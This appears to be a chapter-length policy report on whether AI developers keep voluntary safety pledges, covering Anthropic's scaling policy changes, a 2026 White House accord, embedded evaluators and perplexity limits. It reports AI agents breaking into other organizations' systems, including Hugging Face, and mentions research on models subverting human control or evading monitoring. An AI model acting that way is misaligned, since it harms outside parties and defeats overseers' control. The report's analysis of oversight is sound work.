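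Neither experiment let players make a pledge. Fernández Domingos and Han say researchers should next test whether measures such as commitments and monitoring can stop players from answering one unsafe choice with another.

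## Have AI developers kept their safety pledges?

AI developers have kept some of their safety pledges, but outsiders cannot check many of the others. At least one company rewrote its central promise before it became burdensome to keep. None of the main pledges stated a penalty for breaking them. Clear breaches are rare, partly because many of the pledges were too vague to define what would count as one.

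### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. These included testing new models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The administration said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it would also develop an executive order and pursue legislation. It announced eight more companies that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and Apple joined in July 2024.

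Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the July announcement, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The promises were close to cheap talk, although a company that publicly broke its word to the White House still risked embarrassment.

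The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders had promised nothing about its new models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. If they found no adequate evidence, the company scored zero on that criterion.

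The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. All six had signed in the first round, so they had about 17 months to act before the cut-off, while Apple had five months.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy. The three criteria were security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access. Eleven companies met none of them, and the average score across all 16 was 17 per cent. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore met about 8 of a possible 15 criteria in total.

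A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies may have done more than they disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some signers also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

The scores can be too generous. A published description of a testing programme counts as evidence even if staff later rush the tests. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed anything because of its pledge, a difficulty economists also had with the sulphur treaties. A company that already tested its models in 2023 could score well by carrying on as before.

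Several of the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but a company could halve its team and still argue that the remaining staff had more influence. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company report on its actions six months after signing.

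### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check because they included a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to define the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

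*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve companies that had published safety policies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty companies had signed the pledge by then. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish the policy within three months, but missed that deadline.

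The companies that published no policy broke a clear promise and faced no formal penalty. Those that published one had kept the cheapest part of the pledge, because each company chose its own thresholds and writing a policy costs far less than withholding a model that customers would pay for.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Many company policies are if-then pledges. The company promises that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or hold the model back. Anthropic introduced an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said Anthropic would temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

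Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Some changes loosened the policy. Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate independently. But it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

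The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

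Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The difference is clearest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system show that even the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. For itself, it promises ambitious security research projects, which a company could complete and still be unable to prevent such a theft.

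The firmest promises in the new version are about procedure. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, about once a year, commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared on time far more easily than whether a model is safe, but a company can publish every report on schedule and still take large risks.

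### When a promise depends on rivals

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
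| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that theirs is safe | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, even though that is the case in which the race model predicts that unsafe conduct will spread. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by citing the risks that others are already taking, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the risk report, which makes it harder to take the decision casually.

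These promises also differ from the conditional pledge in the five-player game, which became binding once everyone had signed. Anthropic's second promise depends on what competitors do and on whether Anthropic has strong evidence of it. Suppose two evenly matched developers each promised to be safe if the other was. Both could then race without breaking their word, because neither developer's condition would be met. Kalai and colleagues designed their commitments to avoid this circularity.

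The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The company also says it would remain more cautious than the rival.

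OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival is careless, while Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if all its relevant competitors are careful. So when nobody can tell how careful the others are, OpenAI must still meet its requirements, but Anthropic is free to go ahead. Each company decides for itself whether its condition holds, and neither owes a penalty if it is wrong.

The case against such clauses is that one careless company can lead every developer to weaken its safeguards. If a rival releases a dangerous system and OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response, a third developer can cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more cautious than the rival would slow this process but not stop it, because the rival may have almost no safeguards.

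The case for attaching conditions to a pledge is that nobody would have believed an unconditional promise anyway. In the race model, a developer facing an unsafe rival does far better by racing than by staying safe. An Anthropic executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that states its conditions openly at least tells its rivals what would persuade it to hold back.

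The race model explains why a developer might abandon a pause, but it does not support Anthropic's further claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In the model, a second racer only adds danger. Anthropic's claim depends on benefits the model leaves out, such as safety research on the most advanced systems and influence over policy. If those benefits are large, the conditional promise is better for the public than the original one, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing they are large.

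### Revised or broken?

People who followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy closely disagree about whether the company broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and it accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

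A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejected this defence. Anthropic employees had told the commenter that the policy might change as the company learned more, not that it depended on what other companies did. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written the promise as conditional if it had meant it that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some of them had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

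This was a revision under the policy's own terms. Unlike a company that cheats in secret, Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and published a list of what it had changed. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to make that sacrifice. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic to pause lost as much as if it had broken the promise.

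The original pledge was therefore weaker than it looked, because the developer could cancel it without penalty, like the players in Song and Han's model who signed agreements and then left.

Anthropic did lose some trust, which is a kind of penalty. Other developers lost some too, since some observers now doubt all such promises. A company deciding whether to weaken its own policy has no reason to consider that harm to its rivals.

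### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement at the White House. Trump posted it online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four steps that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should take:

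- Set up internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- Have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

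The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that the steps might eventually be worth turning into law, but the agreement created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

Every signer of the accord except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, which already included outside testing of models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, were not among the six signers.

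The board committee and the internal team that checks the controls are the most specific additions, since outsiders can at least ask whether a company has them. But an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design allows large risks. The four steps also set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or delay a release, and no limit on how fast it may develop AI. Companies could therefore offset part of any extra safety work by speeding up, as the labs in Gan's model did.

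*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves important questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm to the public. His objection matches the weakness in the race model, where developers ignore harm to outsiders.

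At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people. More than two months later, the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These dates make it easier to check whether the companies keep the agreement, provided they disclose whom they have hired and what the boards have reviewed.

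### A model that OpenAI held back

The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all, and that it had to be able to make very confident claims about safety.

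Holding back a model is better evidence of good faith than signing a pledge, because the company loses or delays income from the model. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own judgement of the model, but a company has little reason to invent safety problems in its own product, so its concerns are easier to believe than an assurance of safety.

Even so, a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. OpenAI was already facing a class-action lawsuit after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident could have cost it more than delaying the model would. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns at some cost to itself, but pausing for a year while rivals moved ahead would be much harder.

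Three of the companies that signed the September agreement had also disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents. Such disclosures expose the companies to lawsuits and bad publicity, so they too are evidence of some good faith, though weaker evidence when the victim might have discovered the intrusion anyway.

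Other evidence from that autumn counts against OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster model testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had earned the highest score for keeping its 2023 commitments, but that measure relied entirely on what companies chose to publish.

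## What would make a joint pledge by AI developers hold?

A joint pledge to slow AI development is likely to hold if others can see a breach, if a developer would lose more than it gained by breaking the pledge, and if developers outside the pledge cannot undo its effect. Company leaders proposed several such pledges in 2026. They have done the most to meet the first condition, by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Existing fines are tiny compared with the value of leading in AI, and nobody has settled how to deal with developers who refuse to join.

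### The proposals of 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement contains no promises about their own companies' conduct, since each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

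In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's.
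- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. The other two need agreement.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes setting such limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

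Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

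Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to pace the frontier as a whole. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two more steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

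These steps require far less sacrifice from Anthropic than the open-ended pause it stopped promising in February. This is roughly what the race model predicts, because a developer that is careful alone loses the prize. A company with a lead of several months can lose six weeks and stay ahead, but it would probably need its rivals to slow down too if it delayed for a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

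Outsiders normally cannot see how a company trains its models, so promises about training are hard to verify. Amodei therefore calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Anthropic gave the evaluation nonprofit METR this kind of access first. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its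 risk assessments.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match this. In November the company signed agreements with four organizations, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
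- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers shared this view. In early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion on its main questions (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During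 AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

Access of this kind depends on the developer's continuing consent. A developer that planned to break a pledge could first restrict its evaluators' access and give a plausible reason. A joint pledge could address this by treating refusal of agreed access as a breach, so the other signers would not have to prove what the developer was hiding.

The right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how these removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

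*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a breach of a speed limit, because a cheat in the race model can win if it goes unpunished for long enough. A pledge could let evaluators tell the other signers about a suspected breach at once and publish the technical details later.

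### What METR was able to publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an embedded evaluator can find out a lot, much of which the public may never see. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

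Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay start to apply when AI about doubles the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, but Anthropic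 measures the doubling against an earlier period than METR did, so METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report was arguably accurate, but it did not show how close the company was to a threshold it had set itself, which readers learned only from METR.

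METR published this review sixteen weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. If a pledge relied on reports this slow, they would often reveal a breach only after the developer had gained from it.

Redaction is a smaller problem for a clear limit than for a vague one. Rival signers need to know whether a company has kept its promise, and an evaluator can tell them without revealing the company's research. If a company promises not to start a certain training run before January, an evaluator such as METR could say yes or no. If it promises to keep AI from accelerating research too much, the evaluator has to make a judgement. Other companies may want to see the evidence before they accept that judgement, but the evidence is what Anthropic would least like them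 to have.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the claims auditors would check. Companies do not yet make structured, standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove true or false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around specific safety claims. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might eventually apply the same test to both, but at present the two companies have given it different tasks on different terms.

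### Limits based on perplexity

Perplexity appeals to supporters of a limit because it is a number. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models give the right words higher probabilities and so have lower perplexity, which means a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

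Developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses in reply to Pachocki and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

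*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes OpenAI's models in its evidence. Its table combines the losses that OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes performance on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
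| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable by 12 points. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss would also give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

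Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put more effort into everything else, and progress would then slow by less than half.

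Developers could manipulate the measure as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, so is the model's perplexity. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but a company could find subtler ones. It could also change its training methods for good reasons and make the score hard to interpret. The paper concludes that skilled auditors would have to read the training code and data.

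Scores from different companies are not directly comparable either, because each company uses its own test data and units. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that models split text into fragments differently, which also affects the score. This problem looks the easiest to solve. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared test. Until then, each company could promise not to go below its latest score, and an evaluator would only need to compare that company's models with each other.

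According to Faisal, Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Embedded evaluators would verify them. This combination would be harder to bypass with reinforcement learning, but some of the measures are much less precise than perplexity. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the data. With a limit of 2, the same company would comply under one reasonable analysis and break the pledge under another. Heavy penalties would then fall on some honest companies, which might therefore prefer not to sign.

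So a limit on perplexity may still be useful alongside other limits. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and he wanted limits to use other measurements too. Larsen and colleagues support his proposal despite their criticisms, because they think a first standard would slow progress somewhat and give companies something to improve.

### What a broken promise costs

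The longer a limit holds, the more a company may gain by breaking it. Developers can keep finding better training methods while the limit prevents them from using them. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. A company that broke the limit after a year could apply a year's discoveries at once and nearly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. A penalty large enough to deter a breach in the first month may therefore be too small in the twelfth. Larsen and colleagues suggest also limiting research on pretraining methods, though evaluators would find that harder to check than a large training run.

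A few laws penalize AI companies for breaking their own commitments, though none yet limits the pace of AI development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

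A company could make a pacing pledge legally enforceable in California by writing it into its framework. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause without owing anything. A pledge that a company may cancel only after a year's notice would be much stronger, because rivals would have time to respond.

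SB 53 may also fail to cover many of the models it was meant for. It applies to models whose training, including reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. If Anthropic's count includes all the training that the law counts, SB 53 did not require the promises in the company's framework to cover those models.

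US law on deceptive statements applies whatever the size of the model. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but once it has obtained an order against the company, it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order. But a company that openly abandons a pledge has probably deceived nobody, unless it never meant to keep the pledge.

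The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Developers of general-purpose models may sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply. In the 2021 race model, by contrast, a developer that honestly declines to sign has no obligations. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

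The next table compares the maximum penalties with the income of an imaginary developer that takes in $40 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The race model gives a rough estimate of how large a fine would deter cheating. At a risk of 0.5, a developer that breaks the pledge while its rival stays safe gains about 25 more a round than it would if both were safe. Over 67 rounds this comes to about 1,700, or 17 per cent of the prize. If the lead in AI were worth $100 billion, a fine that was certain to be paid would have to exceed about $17 billion, which is 14 times the European maximum for the imaginary developer. If only half of all breaches were detected, the fine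 would have to exceed about $34 billion. The real prize is unknown and may be much larger.

Besides fining a developer for a breach, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, which could cost the developer far more than 3 per cent of its turnover. Like the approval a vaccine needs before sale, this power could keep a developer that cheats from collecting the whole prize. But a company can use a new model privately to speed up its own research, and the Act largely exempts models that are still in development and not yet on the market. The proposals of 2026 are mainly about that private use.

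Companies could agree to larger penalties among themselves, for example by depositing several billion dollars with a neutral body. But the companies with the most to gain from cheating would probably resist a deposit large enough to deter them, and the agreement would have to survive an antitrust challenge.

### Developers outside the agreement

A few developers cannot safely slow down for long if a capable rival stays out of the pledge. They would soon want to race too, as in the race model. The rival also has less reason to join once the others have slowed down, as with countries outside a climate treaty.

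If the best outsider's speed does not depend on the signers' speed, the most time signers can gain for safety work before it catches up is the length of their lead. Suppose they are eight months ahead and halve their speed while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after sixteen months. By then the signers have made the progress that would normally have taken eight months, so they have gained eight months for safety work. A milder slowdown would last longer but gain the same amount.

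Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. On this reckoning, American companies could get that only if they led by that much or if their rivals also slowed down. Outsiders who learn by copying the leaders might slow down without meaning to. But theft would shorten the lead, and an overhang of unused discoveries gives thieves more to steal. Amodei gave better security for model weights as one of the main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next model.

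The most important outsiders are in China, whose companies make the best models that anyone can download. A pledge by American companies would not bind them. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which hold back Chinese developers by limiting their access to advanced chips. The controls could lengthen the American lead, which a slowdown would use up. But Chinese leaders may see export controls combined with a request for restraint as an attempt to keep China behind, and would then have less reason to agree.

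The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). A hotline may help after an accident, but it does not show either country how fast the other is developing AI. For that, the two governments would need some means of verification, and neither is likely to admit foreign evaluators to its leading companies as readily as Anthropic admitted METR.

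Models with downloadable weights raise another difficulty, because a later agreement could stop a company from releasing its next model but could not recall those already released. Anyone with enough computing power can train a released model further, and Ivanov's estimate suggests that a good deal of progress is possible without better pretraining. Still, further training at the frontier takes a great deal of computing power, so the few organizations that could do it on a large scale would be easier to identify than everyone who has a copy.

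A conditional pledge could take effect once all the leading American companies had joined, and lapse if an outsider was less than, say, three months behind them. This would make joining less risky. But the signers would have reason to exaggerate how close the outsider was, so an independent evaluator should decide whether that condition is met.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic set out similar requirements in June. The company said a pause would last only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they were complying. It pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Those treaties let inspectors count missiles and launchers, but training runs are harder to count, although they need large data centres.

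### Antitrust law

Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. In 1969, the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The carmakers were not trying to protect the public, but the case suggests that an agreement to slow innovation can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.

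Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said competition forced them to take risks. A shared safety standard would be easier to defend, since courts often allow standards that benefit the public and leave companies free to compete in other ways.

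Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman thinks labs need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Both can be right, because they may have different kinds of coordination in mind. Each company can publish its own perplexity scores and adopt its own limit, and antitrust law does not forbid a company from following a rival's example. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a measure that labs could use individually.

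Limits that each company adopts alone are the easiest to abandon. A pledge is more likely to hold if it takes effect only when rivals join, lets signers check that the others are complying, and penalizes any signer that breaks it. A price-fixing cartel needs the same features, so each one makes a joint pledge look more like an illegal agreement. Companies can avoid an antitrust case by keeping their promises separate, but then each has less reason to trust that the others will keep theirs.

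Congress could remove this difficulty by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law, or by turning the limits into law, in which case the companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. A president's general encouragement is not enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of federal officials. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September therefore gives them a reason to meet and discuss standards, but it would probably not protect them if they agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

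### Who gains, and who should decide

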